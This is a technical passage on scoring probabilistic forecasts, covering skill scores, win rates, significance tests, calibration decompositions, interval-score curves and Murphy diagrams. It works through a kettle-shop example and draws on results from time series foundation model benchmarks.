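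*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split in its sales data. A neural network called TFT had the best CRPS relative to the seasonal naive forecast, 0.364, but an average rank of only 8.0. The foundation model TimesFM had almost the same relative CRPS, 0.365, and the best average rank, 2.75. *EIDOS* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the average rank alongside the geometric mean to guard against outliers. But the average rank ignores the size of an error, so it is a poor measure for a user who would be harmed by a very large one.

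Win rates also depend on which other models take part. Suppose A beats B on two tasks out of three, so their win rates are 67% and 33%. Two weaker models then join. They lose to both A and B on the first two tasks, but on the third they beat A and lose to B. A's win rate stays at 67% while B's rises to 78%, although neither has changed its forecasts. This matters when a leaderboard keeps growing. Shchur and colleagues report 21 models, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) compares its model with a field of 29. Skill scores remain comparable as models join, because the baseline is fixed.

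Skill scores are not comparable across benchmarks with different baselines. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) measures skill against a forecast that repeats the last value, on simulated data in which outside events change the outcome. The large language model Claude Opus 4.8 has a skill score of 72.5% there. This does not show that it forecasts better than Chronos-2, which has 47.3% on fev-bench, because the tasks and baselines differ.

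Benchmarks also need a rule for missing results. On fev-bench, a model that crashes or runs out of time on a task receives the seasonal naive forecast's score. If its developers report that they trained it on a task's data, it receives the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. Moirai-2.0 receives Chronos-Bolt's score on 28 of the 100 tasks, so its skill score of 39.3% partly reflects Chronos-Bolt's performance. Chronos-Bolt's own skill score is 38.9%. Leaving out missing forecasts would favour forecasters who skip difficult weeks. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes software that compares each pair of models only on the forecasts both made, then combines these comparisons into a relative skill score.

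### How noisy an average score is

A correct 95% interval rarely misses, but each miss adds a large penalty to the score. With the shop's usual bell curve, the interval score has a standard deviation of 90 kettles, or 0.96 of its mean, and the CRPS has one of 8.1 kettles, or 0.71 of its mean. After 100 independent months, the standard error of the average is therefore 9.6% of the mean for the interval score and 7.1% for the CRPS. The quantile loss at level 0.975 is noisier than either, with a standard deviation of 1.3 times its mean.

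A short test can easily favour intervals that are too narrow. If a forecaster's 95% intervals are 20% too narrow, there is still a 22% chance that they contain all twelve monthly outcomes in a year. That forecaster then scores better every month than one whose intervals have the correct width.

The reliability of a comparison between two methods depends on the noise in the *difference* between their scores. Both are scored on the same outcomes, so a surprising month usually raises both scores and much of the noise cancels. The next table compares the correct forecaster with two flawed ones. The last column gives the number of independent months needed for the expected average difference to reach twice its standard error, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance.

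| Rival's error | Score | Average difference | Standard deviation of the difference | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 20% too small | 95% interval score | 9.3 | 78 | 280 |
| Standard deviation 20% too small | CRPS | 0.125 | 0.95 | 230 |
| Mean ten kettles too low | 95% interval score | 12.4 | 88 | 200 |
| Mean ten kettles too low | CRPS | 1.40 | 5.7 | 67 |

The error in the spread raises the interval score by 10% and the CRPS by only 1%, yet detecting it takes slightly fewer months with the CRPS. A small percentage difference can therefore be more reliable than a large one. Detecting the error in the mean takes three times as many months with the interval score as with the CRPS, because this error changes the interval score only when an outcome falls outside one of the intervals.

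Detecting the error in the spread with the CRPS takes 230 months when both forecasters face the same months, but would take about 37,000 if they faced separate sets of months. Separate error bars around two average scores ignore this pairing, so an overlap between them doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

### Testing whether a difference is real

The most common test for such differences is the Diebold–Mariano test. The evaluator subtracts one method's score from the other's at each date, giving differences d₁ to d_n, and calculates

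DM = (average difference) ÷ √(V/n).

If the differences are independent over time, V is their variance. If they are correlated, the evaluator adds to that variance twice the covariance between differences one step apart, two steps apart and so on. This is usually necessary for forecasts several steps ahead. Three-month-ahead forecasts issued in January and February share two months of unexpected events, so their errors tend to be similar. When the methods are equally good and n is large, DM has approximately a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

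The shop's 280 months are more than 23 years, so one product rarely provides enough data. Evaluators therefore combine many series, but related series contain less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the score differences for 50 regions have a pairwise correlation of 0.2. Their average is then as noisy as the average of fewer than five independent regions. A test that treated all 50 as independent would overstate the DM value by a factor of 3.3, so a difference due to chance could easily seem significant.

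Bracher and colleagues note that the Diebold–Mariano test has no widely accepted extension for forecasts of many dependent series or locations, and that forecasts at several horizons raise similar difficulties. They also warn that scores tend to vary more at longer horizons and can dominate an average, especially for cumulative counts such as total deaths. They suggest examining each horizon separately.

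One practical approach is to average the differences over all regions at each date and apply the test to that single series. This accounts for the correlation between regions, but n is then the number of dates, however many regions there are. This approach is of little use for a competition like M5, which scored all 42,840 series on the same 28 days. A method that happened to suit those four weeks could have done well on thousands of series at once.

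Shchur and colleagues resample tasks instead of dates. They draw 100 tasks at random from fev-bench's 100, allowing repeats, recalculate the skill scores and win rates for each pair of models, and do this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms a confidence interval. Chronos-2 was significantly ahead of every other model. The difference between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, with skill scores of 42.6% and 42.2%, was not significant, and either could have come second with a different selection of tasks.

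This method treats the tasks as independent, which is only partly true. Electricity data from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, for example, appear in four tasks, at hourly, daily, weekly and monthly frequency. A model that suits these data may do well on all four, so the intervals probably understate the true uncertainty somewhat. The rankings can also be checked by changing the weights. When Shchur and colleagues gave each frequency group equal weight, the top three stayed in place, but FlowState overtook Toto-1.0 on skill score. *TimeRSI* reports first place for its own system on all four fev-bench metrics, including both the SQL and the wQL, so its lead does not depend on which of those two denominators is used.

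## Calibration and sharpness inside one number

The interval score, the CRPS and averaged quantile losses each combine calibration, sharpness and the accuracy of the centre into one number. A method can therefore lead on average score because it does well on one of these, even if it does poorly on another. This makes a lead hard to interpret even when it is too large to be due to chance.

Suppose advance orders help to predict the shop's sales, and all the distributions are normal. Sales have a long-run mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, but for someone who has seen the orders the standard deviation is only 12. One forecaster uses the orders and gets the mean right every month but reports a standard deviation of 6, so this forecaster's 95% intervals contain only 67% of outcomes. A colleague ignores the orders and issues the correct long-run distribution every month, so the colleague's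 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes. The overconfident forecaster has an expected CRPS of 7.3 kettles, and the calibrated colleague has 11.3. The overconfident forecaster deserves the lower, better score because the orders are so informative, but an owner who took that score as proof of calibration would be relying on 95% intervals that miss a third of outcomes.

### Width, misses below and misses above

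The interval score is the sum of the interval's width, a penalty for outcomes below the interval and a penalty for outcomes above it. The MSIS has the same three parts, each divided by the seasonal naive error. In the earlier quarterly sales example, the MSIS of 7.5 consists of 5.5 for width and 2.0 for the one outcome above its interval.

The weighted interval score multiplies each interval score by α/2, which cancels the penalty factor of 2/α and leaves

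(α/2)·(U − L) + max(L − y, 0) + max(y − U, 0).

Each unit of miss therefore counts the same at every level, while each unit of width counts for less in the wider intervals. The median has no width, so half its absolute error goes to one of the two penalties, depending on which side the outcome fell. Adding up all the levels and dividing by K + ½ gives three components, which Bosse and colleagues call dispersion, overprediction and underprediction in their software. Overprediction is the penalty for outcomes that were lower than forecast. In the earlier example with sales of 120 and a WIS of 10.7, dispersion is 3.9, underprediction is 6.8 and overprediction is zero.

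The split can separate forecasters whose totals are the same. Here are three 95% intervals for the shop's usual bell curve:

| Interval | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty below | Expected penalty above | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.8 to 131.2 | 88.1% | 62.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 103.2 |
| 50 to 150 | 98.8% | 100.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 103.2 |
| 69.7 to 148.1 | 92.7% | 78.4 | 22.7 | 2.1 | 103.2 |

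All three intervals score 103.2, about 10% worse than the correct interval's 93.5. The top one is too narrow, the middle one is too wide, and the bottom one has the right width but sits nine kettles too high. They need different corrections, which can't be identified from the total score alone.

Bosse and colleagues warn that unequal penalties don't always mean a forecast is biased. For the new kettle, whose first-month sales are exponentially distributed, the correct central interval is 2.5 to 369, and outcomes fall below it exactly as often as above it. But the expected penalty is 1.3 below and 100 above, because sales can't fall far below 2.5 but can go far beyond 369. To check for bias, an evaluator should count the misses on each side as well as add up their sizes.

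### Two influenza models

Bracher and colleagues applied the split to one-week-ahead forecasts of influenza-like illness in the United States during the 2016/17 season. They compared KCDE, which builds a distribution from similar situations in past data, with SARIMA, a seasonal version of the ARIMA model. The average WIS was 0.25 percentage points for KCDE and 0.35 for SARIMA. The two models' intervals had similar average widths, so nearly all of SARIMA's disadvantage came from larger penalties for misses.

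KCDE was worse calibrated than SARIMA at the 80% level. Its intervals contained every outcome, while SARIMA's contained 88%. KCDE still had the better score because its forecasts were closer to the outcomes, and its intervals could have been even narrower.

Bracher and colleagues checked calibration with a histogram of where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution, divided into tenths. A calibrated model should have about the same number of outcomes in each tenth. A U shape means the forecasts are too narrow, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope indicates bias. Both models' histograms had a hump, and hardly any outcomes fell in KCDE's two outermost tenths. The check also works for forecasts reported as quantiles, if there are enough quantiles.

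A flat histogram is only weak evidence of calibration, because errors in different circumstances can cancel out. Bosse and colleagues also advise against formal tests of flatness in most applications, because forecasts made close together tend to have related errors.

### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

Width is not a measure of miscalibration. The correct 95% interval for the shop has a width of 78.4 and an expected penalty of 15.1, and its calibration is perfect. A different decomposition, which meteorologists have long used, isolates calibration:

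average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Meteorologists often call the first two terms reliability and resolution. The evaluator calculates the three terms by scoring two further sets of forecasts on the same outcomes. One set uses the long-run distribution of outcomes as every forecast, and its score is the uncertainty, which no forecaster can influence. The other set is a recalibrated version of the original forecasts, with each forecast replaced by the distribution of outcomes that followed similar forecasts. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the long-run distribution. Miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones.

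For the overconfident forecaster with the advance orders, recalibration changes the standard deviation from 6 to 12 and lowers the CRPS from 7.32 to 6.77. The decomposition is therefore

7.32 = 0.55 − 4.51 + 11.28.

The colleague who ignores the orders has no miscalibration and no discrimination, and scores 11.28. The overconfident forecaster can remove the 0.55 by doubling the reported standard deviation, but the colleague can't improve without new information.

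In practice, "forecasts like it" is hard to define. If no two forecasts are identical, each has a single outcome, and the recalibrated forecast puts all its probability on that outcome. Its CRPS is then zero, so the whole original score counts as miscalibration. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways around this. It proposes assuming only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes, and fitting the best-scoring distributions that respect this order. Other methods recalibrate each quantile or each threshold separately. Hersbach's popular method for ensembles is related to the histogram check but can give a negative value for discrimination.

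The choice of method matters a great deal. These are results for one-day-ahead forecasts of rainfall at Frankfurt Airport from the 52 runs of the European weather centre's ensemble. The CRPS is 0.75 mm and the uncertainty is 1.21 mm in every row:

| Method of recalibration | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Group only identical forecasts | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| Assume that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes | 0.34 | 0.80 |
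| Each quantile separately | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Each threshold separately | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Hersbach | 0.08 | 0.54 |

Saying that miscalibration makes up a tenth of the score, or nearly half of it, means little unless the evaluator names the method used to calculate that share. Comparing models by one method is safer. Arnold and colleagues did this for forecasts of 2015 and 2016 rainfall in Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich. The raw ensemble discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated. Statistical corrections trained on earlier years improved the CRPS considerably. Corrections that assumed a fixed shape for the distribution kept more of the discrimination, while more flexible ones achieved better calibration. Forecasts up to five days ahead scored worse than one-day forecasts because they discriminated less.

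Allen and colleagues extended the decomposition to the interval score. In a simulation modelled on the one by Gneiting and colleagues, the climatological forecaster, who ignored the signal, issued 90% intervals that covered 91% of outcomes and had an average score of 5.92. The unfocused forecaster's intervals covered 89% and scored 4.56. Their coverage was about right overall but wrong conditional on the forecast issued, and their extra information lowered the score by more than this miscalibration raised it. A forecaster who shifted every interval by a full unit, up or down at random, scored 6.55, so in that case miscalibration outweighed the information.

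They also compared eight methods on data about pupils in Tennessee. Every method had roughly the right coverage, yet most scored worse than a single fixed interval would have. The fixed interval had an unfair advantage, because its ends were quantiles of the test outcomes. The dataset also had 433 test cases, slightly fewer than the 500 that Allen and colleagues recommend for estimating the separate terms.

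### Measuring calibration directly

Several studies had used the CRPS, wQL and MSIS to argue that time series foundation models are well calibrated. Adler, Chang and colleagues objected in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) that these scores can reflect accuracy and sharpness more than calibration, and they measured calibration separately. They tested five foundation models and two baselines, ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS, on six datasets: online reviews, M5 sales, blood glucose, heart rate, crime reports and patents.

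Their main measure, the probabilistic calibration error (PCE), uses the nine deciles. It is the average absolute difference between each decile's level and the share of outcomes that fell below the forecast quantile. If 84% of outcomes fall below the 0.9 quantile, the difference at that level is 0.06. They also measured whether intervals covered too many or too few outcomes, and how wide the intervals were compared with the spread of the data.

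The foundation models had a PCE near or below 0.05 on every dataset except patents, where all seven methods were poorly calibrated. On the other five datasets, the baselines mostly scored between 0.06 and 0.20. These results supported the earlier studies' conclusion, which had rested on indirect evidence. Adler and colleagues suggest that the foundation models were well calibrated because they were trained on quantile loss. If so, minimising a loss that mixes calibration with sharpness was enough to produce both. These results are for forecasts 64 steps ahead. Some of the models had to feed their own forecasts back in to reach 256 steps, and they became overconfident when they did.

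On the glucose data, the wQL and the PCE disagreed about ARIMA:

| Model | wQL | Point error (MASE) | PCE | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 56.3 | 5.96 | 0.141 | 1.97 |
| TiRex | 56.6 | 5.84 | 0.031 | 0.91 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 57.9 | 5.99 | 0.033 | 0.97 |
| TimesFM | 58.2 | 6.05 | 0.050 | 1.00 |
| YingLong | 58.4 | 6.04 | 0.042 | 0.76 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 61.2 | 6.36 | 0.036 | 1.00 |
| N-BEATS | 64.9 | 7.33 | 0.092 | 1.73 |

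ARIMA has the best wQL and the worst PCE. Its intervals were about twice as wide as TiRex's. The intervals that should have covered 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of outcomes covered 78% on average instead of 50%. Ranking the models by wQL gives the same order as ranking them by point error, except that two neighbouring pairs are swapped. Adler and colleagues found that the wQL and the MSIS often tracked point error closely across the series within a dataset.

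Some of that correlation would appear even if every forecast distribution were correct. For a correct normal forecast, the CRPS and the absolute error of the median are both proportional to the standard deviation, so both are higher for series that are hard to predict. A high correlation across series therefore doesn't show that a score is insensitive to calibration.

The heart rate data suggest that it does not. ARIMA's point error there was only 2% higher than TiRex's, but its wQL was 47% higher, and its intervals were more than three times as wide. ARIMA had both the worst wQL and the worst PCE on the same four of the six datasets. Glucose is an exception, but ARIMA led TiRex there by only 0.5% on data from 16 people, which could easily be chance. On the crime data, N-BEATS had the best wQL despite a PCE of 0.103 and the second-worst point error, so neither point error nor calibration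 accounts for every result.

ARIMA's wide intervals may also be partly due to how the study produced them. On simulated normal noise, where ARIMA can in principle be perfect, they were again twice the correct width. The study is therefore weak evidence about ARIMA in general. It still gives good reason for caution about the wQL, because a method with intervals far too wide came first on one dataset.

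### What a calibration measure rewards

A proper score is supposed to reward useful sharpness, but the PCE does not. As Adler and colleagues acknowledge, a forecaster can get a nearly perfect PCE by issuing the long-run distribution every time. The shop forecaster who ignores the advance orders would get a better PCE than the one who uses them and is overconfident. The trick of alternating between infinite and useless intervals also works if the forecaster sets quantiles to plus infinity at the right frequency and to minus infinity otherwise.

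Reporting a measure of width next to the PCE exposes these tactics, but two numbers don't always give a ranking. On glucose, YingLong's intervals were narrower than TiRex's, but its calibration was slightly worse. Ranking the two models requires deciding how much calibration error the extra sharpness is worth. A proper score weighs the two by a fixed rule, and TiRex has the better wQL here.

The penalty for miscalibration can seem small. If outcomes are normal and the forecasts are centred correctly, making the intervals twice as wide as they should be raises the loss on the nine deciles by 15%. A perfectly calibrated but somewhat less accurate model could have the same loss. A hospital that reads the 0.9 quantile as a one-in-ten risk needs that probability to be right, so after using the score to choose between models, it should check directly how often outcomes exceed that quantile.

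### A curve instead of an average

*An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues, July 2026) proposes plotting the two parts of the interval score against each other. The name refers to the ROC curve, which shows the trade-off between true and false alarms for a yes-or-no classifier as its threshold varies. For each central interval a forecaster could issue, from the narrowest to the widest, the evaluator plots the average width on the horizontal axis and the average distance of outcomes from the interval on the vertical axis, with outcomes inside the interval counted as zero.

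For the shop's correct forecast, the curve passes through these points:

| Interval | Average width | Average miss distance |
|---|---|---|
| Median only | 0 | 16.0 |
| 50% | 27.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 51.3 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 78.4 | 0.4 |

The interval score adds 2/α times the miss distance to the width, so all points with the same score lie on a straight line with slope −α/2. The evaluator finds the best interval for a 95% target by sliding a line with slope −0.025 upwards until it first touches the curve. For the correct forecast, the line touches at the 95% interval. If the line touches a forecaster's curve at the interval labelled 99%, that forecaster's intervals are too narrow for their labels, and relabelling them would improve the score.

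Milanesi and colleagues prove that no forecaster's curve can go below the true distribution's curve, which is always convex. If one forecaster's curve lies below another's everywhere, that forecaster can achieve a better interval score at every level once both have chosen their best labels. If the curves cross, the better forecaster depends on the level, which a single average such as the WIS can hide. In one of their simulated examples, the curves cross because one forecaster is better for narrow intervals and the other for wide ones. They suggest combining the two by using whichever has the lower score at each level, although the resulting intervals may not nest inside one another.

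The curve separates the three shop forecasters who all scored 103.2. Suppose each has a normal forecast distribution. The one whose intervals are too narrow and the one whose intervals are too wide have the same curve as the correct forecaster, because they issue the same intervals under different labels. Relabelling would lower both their scores to 93.5. The third forecaster, whose intervals sit nine kettles too high, has a higher curve, and even the best label would lower the score only to 101.6.

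However, the curve alone can't show that a forecaster's labels are wrong. Milanesi and colleagues prove that, when forecasters use no extra information and the true distribution is symmetric, all symmetric forecasts with the correct median have the same curve. Their example is a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. To check the labels, the evaluator has to mark the stated levels along the curve and compare them with the points where the lines touch. The curve also combines misses below and above the interval, so unlike the three-way split, it doesn't show their direction. Both of the paper's worked comparisons use simulated data. With real data, an evaluator who relabels intervals to fit past outcomes should test the new labels on later outcomes.

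## Why the scores can rank the same forecasts differently

The shop forecaster who used the advance orders but reported half the correct standard deviation had an expected CRPS of 7.3 kettles, compared with 11.3 for the calibrated colleague who ignored the orders. The 95% interval score reverses this ranking, at 106.6 for the overconfident forecaster and 93.5 for the colleague. Both scores are proper, and these are exact expected values, so more data would not remove the difference in ranking. Waghmare and Ziegel regard such differences as unavoidable when forecasts are imperfect, and conclude that the evaluator has to choose a score that suits the application.

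### Conditions that guarantee agreement

The true distribution has the best expected score under every proper score. Proper scores also agree on how to rank two forecasters who both use their information perfectly, if one knows everything the other knows. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove in *The role of the information set for forecasting* that the better-informed forecaster never has a worse expected score.

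Each month, the better-informed forecaster reports the distribution that sales follow given what this forecaster knows. Under a proper score, no other forecast, including the colleague's, does better in expectation. This holds every month, so it also holds on average.

Under a strictly proper score, the two forecasters tie only if their forecasts are always the same. Under a score of a single quantile, they can also tie when the rest of their forecasts differ. Suppose that in half of all months the shop's sales follow the usual bell curve, and in the other half they follow one with mean 74.4 and standard deviation 40. The 0.9 quantile is 125.6 kettles in both kinds of month. A forecaster who knows which kind is coming and one who does not will both report 125.6, so they have the same quantile loss at that level. The expected CRPS is 16.9 kettles for the forecaster who knows and 18.8 for the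 one who does not. Holzmann and Eulert give an example of this form.

Jordan (2016), in *Facets of Forecast Evaluation*, describes a stronger result by Tsyplakov, in which only the better-informed forecaster has to be perfect. The other forecaster can't get a better expected score, however they use the information the two share.

The ranking of two flawed forecasters is also certain when one's quantile always lies between the correct quantile and the other's. The closer forecaster then has the lower expected loss under every consistent score for that quantile. For example, a forecaster with the right centre and a standard deviation of 18 kettles beats one with the same centre and a standard deviation of 16 at every level except the median, where they tie.

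A forecaster with a lower expected quantile loss at every level also does better on every score that sums those losses with non-negative weights. These scores include the interval score, the weighted interval score and the CRPS, but not the logarithmic score. When scores are averaged over many series, the forecaster must also have the lower loss on each series, because otherwise the scaling can change the ranking.

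Real comparisons rarely meet these conditions, and Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that the ranking then generally depends on the score.

### Five forecasters

The simulation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* includes both guaranteed and open comparisons. Five forecasters predict how many months each of 10,000 products will last. Each lifetime is the sum of three independent random parts, with means of three, two and one months.

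- Lucy knows only the long-run distribution of lifetimes.
- Muli also knows the first part.
- Hannah knows the first two parts.
- Penny knows the same as Hannah, but assumes that the last part is half as long on average as it really is.
- Omar also knows the same as Hannah, but assumes that the last part is three times as long.

Lucy, Muli and Hannah use their information perfectly. Theory therefore guarantees that Hannah beats everyone and that Muli beats Lucy, which covers five of the ten possible pairs. These are the average scores, with the interval score converted to the scale used here:

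| Forecaster | CRPS | Quantile loss at 0.9 | 50% interval score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | 1.374 | 0.506 | 6.18 | 2.275 |
| Muli | 0.949 | 0.372 | 4.27 | 1.858 |
| Hannah | 0.495 | 0.229 | 2.23 | 0.992 |
| Penny | 0.576 | 0.325 | 2.56 | 1.290 |
| Omar | 1.001 | 0.593 | 4.50 | 1.429 |

All five guaranteed results hold in every column. Two of the other five pairs change order depending on the score. Omar beats Lucy on the CRPS but loses to her on quantile loss at level 0.9. Muli beats Omar on the CRPS but loses to him on the logarithmic score. Every difference within a column is statistically significant, so chance does not explain the reversals.

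Omar's mistake causes the largest errors at high quantiles. The correct 0.9 quantile for the last part is 2.3 months and his is 6.9, so his 0.9 quantile for the lifetime is always 4.6 months too high. Lucy's forecasts are vague, but her 0.9 quantile has no systematic error. The logarithmic score penalizes Omar less because it uses only the density at the outcome. His density peaks just after the first two parts end, which is also when the product is most likely to fail.

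### A reversal worked in full

The scores can rank two forecasters in opposite orders even when each forecaster has only one simple fault. Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. Forecaster A issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8, which is too narrow. Forecaster B issues one with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 1, which is centred too high. For the shop, A would report a mean of 100 kettles and a standard deviation of 16, and B would report 105 and 20.

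The expected CRPS follows from its formula as a difference of average distances. If the forecast has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the difference between a draw and the outcome is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s = √(1 + σ²). The expected CRPS is therefore

2s·φ(μ/s) + μ·(2Φ(μ/s) − 1) − σ/√π.

For A this gives 1.022 − 0.451 = 0.570, and for B it gives 1.146 − 0.564 = 0.582. A has the better score.

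For a reported quantile q at level τ, the expected quantile loss is

φ(q) + q·(Φ(q) − τ).

The expected 95% interval score is 40 times the sum of these losses at the two ends of the interval. A's interval runs from −1.57 to 1.57, a width of 3.14. On average, 11.7% of outcomes fall outside it, and the expected penalty is 2.00. B's interval runs from −1.71 to 2.21, a width of 3.92. On average, 5.7% of outcomes fall outside it, and the expected penalty is 0.90. Adding width and penalty gives B the better expected score, 4.82 compared with 5.14 for A.

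| Expected score | Correct forecast | A (too narrow) | B (off centre) | Better of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.582 | A |
| 95% interval score | 4.68 | 5.14 | 4.82 | B |
| Quantile loss at 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.411 | A |
| Quantile loss at 0.9 | 0.175 | 0.182 | 0.180 | B |
| Quantile loss at 0.975 | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.060 | B |
| Logarithmic score | 1.419 | 1.477 | 1.450 | B |

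The MSIS ranks them in the same order as the interval score, because both forecasters have the same denominator.

B's quantiles are all off by 0.25. A's error is zero at the median and grows towards the tails, reaching 0.39 at the ends of the 95% interval. A therefore has the lower quantile loss at levels between about 0.11 and 0.87, and B has the lower loss elsewhere. The CRPS ranks A first because it averages the loss over all levels, with little weight on the far tails, and A has the lower loss at most levels. The 95% interval score ranks B first because it uses only levels 0.025 and 0.975, where B has the lower loss. The interval score would rank A first with 50% intervals, and the order changes at intervals of about 77%.

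For small errors, shifting a correct normal forecast by δ standard deviations adds about δ²/(2√π) to the expected CRPS, and getting the standard deviation wrong by a fraction r adds about r²/(4√π). An error of r in the spread therefore raises the expected CRPS as much as a shift of 0.71r standard deviations. It raises the expected 95% interval score as much as a shift of 1.96r standard deviations, because it moves each bound by that distance.

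The MSIS therefore penalizes misplaced outer bounds heavily, while the CRPS gives more weight to a misplaced centre. A's 20% error in the spread is equivalent to shifting the centre by 0.15 standard deviations under the CRPS and by 0.44 under the MSIS. The two scores rank A and B differently if B's centre is off by an amount between these two, which for the shop is an error in the mean of about 3 to 9 kettles.

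Even scores calculated from the same quantiles can rank forecasts differently. At the nine quantile levels used in the M5 competition, A has a lower average doubled quantile loss than B (0.380 against 0.384). But B has a lower plain average of the interval scores for M5's four intervals (4.13 against 4.45), because that average gives the wide intervals much more weight.

### Too narrow or too wide

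*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that a forecast that is too narrow by a given factor has a better expected CRPS than one that is too wide by the same factor, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Reporting double the true standard deviation adds exactly twice as much to the expected CRPS as reporting half of it. The amount a wrong forecast adds stays the same if the forecast and the truth are swapped, and it scales with the units. Reporting 40 when the true standard deviation is 20 therefore adds as much as reporting 20 when the truth is 40. That second case is the same as reporting 10 when the truth is 20, with every number doubled, so it adds twice as much.

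| Reported standard deviation (truth: 20 kettles) | Expected CRPS | Expected 95% interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.2 | 178 |
| 20 | 11.3 | 93.5 |
| 40 | 13.1 | 157 |

The two scores again choose different forecasters. (A standard deviation 20% too small has a slightly worse CRPS than one 20% too large, but these are not errors by the same factor. The counterpart of multiplying by 0.8 is multiplying by 1.25.)

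Buchweitz and colleagues show that the logarithmic score favours the wide forecast for normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, but the narrow one for the inverse gamma distribution. Repeatedly selecting models by CRPS may therefore lead an evaluator to choose overconfident models, while selecting by logarithmic score will often lead to vague ones.

### The same interval with a different distribution

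Two forecasts can have the same interval score but very different CRPS values. The forecaster who expected a hotel either to place a large order or not to puts half the probability in a narrow peak around 65 kettles and half in one around 135. Suppose the hotel was never going to order, so that sales follow the usual bell curve. If each peak has a standard deviation of about 2.6, this forecaster's 95% interval is 61 to 139, the same as that of the correct forecast.

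| Forecast | Expected 95% interval score | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bell curve | 93.5 | 11.3 |
| Two peaks | 93.5 | 17.5 |
| B: mean 105, standard deviation 20 | 96.5 | 11.6 |
| A: mean 100, standard deviation 16 | 102.8 | 11.4 |
| The single number 100 | 638 | 16.0 |

The two-peaked forecast ties for first place on the interval score but comes last on the CRPS, behind even the single-number forecast. It gives almost no probability to sales between 75 and 125 kettles, where most outcomes fall. A shop that only needs to know how bad or good a month could get is no worse off using it, but it would badly mislead a shop that needs the most likely range.

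When data are skewed, two forecasts can tie under the CRPS but differ on the interval score. Suppose first-month sales of the new kettle follow the exponential distribution with mean 100, and two forecasters have the right shape but place it ten kettles too high and ten kettles too low. Their expected CRPS is the same, because the CRPS penalizes equal shifts in either direction equally for any distribution, as Buchweitz and colleagues prove. On the 95% interval score, the high forecast is 19 points worse than the correct one and the low forecast only 9 points worse. Low sales are common for this product, so raising the lower bound from 2.5 to 12.5 kettles leaves about 12% of outcomes below it, while lowering it to −7.5 leaves none.

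### Murphy diagrams

Ehm and colleagues named their plot of a quantile forecaster's average score at each threshold the Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. The score at a threshold θ, which they call an elementary score, is:

- 1 − τ if the outcome is at or below θ and the forecast quantile is above it,
- τ if the forecast quantile is at or below θ and the outcome is above it,
- 0 otherwise.

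This is the shop's regret from one bet on a further kettle. The area under a forecaster's curve is the ordinary quantile loss. The evaluator's choice of weights for the thresholds can change how two forecasters rank only if their curves cross.

For forecasters A and B, the two curves differ only at thresholds between their reported quantiles, so one can read off the result without drawing the plot. Here are their quantiles in kettles:

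| Level | Correct | A | B | Lower quantile loss | Can other weights reverse this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.8 | B | No |
| 0.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 105.0 | A | No |
| 0.9 | 125.6 | 120.5 | 130.6 | B | Yes |
| 0.975 | 139.2 | 131.4 | 144.2 | B | Yes |

At level 0.025 both quantiles are too high and B's is closer, so B scores better under any weights. At level 0.9 the quantiles lie on opposite sides of the correct value. A's quantile leads to wrong bets at thresholds between 120.5 and 125.6 kettles, and B's does so between 125.6 and 130.6. With equal weights, A's expected regret is about 30% larger than B's. If the shop's profit and storage cost per kettle were both 50% higher above 125.6 kettles, B's expected regret would be larger than A's.

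The five-forecaster experiment has a similar crossing. At level 0.9, Omar's curve is below Penny's for thresholds up to about six months and above it beyond about seven. A score that counts only thresholds up to six months gives Omar 0.096 and Penny 0.126. Extending it to twelve months gives Omar 0.509 and Penny 0.311. An engineer deciding whether to replace a part within six months would do better with Omar's quantiles, even though Penny is ahead on all four scores in the earlier table.

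A related plot for the CRPS shows the average Brier score at each threshold. Omar scores better than Muli at thresholds up to about 6.5 months and worse beyond seven months. Across all thresholds, Muli has a small lead on the CRPS.

With real data, the evaluator only has to compare the curves at a finite number of thresholds. For quantiles, Jordan shows that it is enough to check the forecast and outcome values. The long-run distribution's curve is a useful reference. A forecaster whose expected curve dips below it anywhere must have extra information. If the forecaster's curve is also above it somewhere, the forecaster is not using that information perfectly.

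Rankings that hold under every proper score can be rare. Jordan applies the version for yes-or-no events to an artificial dataset of ten forecasters and 21 events, modelled on an online forecasting survey. Only three of the 45 pairs of forecasters have such a ranking.

Sampling noise alone can make two curves in these plots cross. Testing each threshold separately does not show whether one forecaster is better across the whole range. Barendse and Patton (2021), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, developed tests for whole families of scores, including those in Murphy diagrams. In their simulations, the tests worked well at realistic sample sizes, while existing methods became unreliable as more scores were compared.

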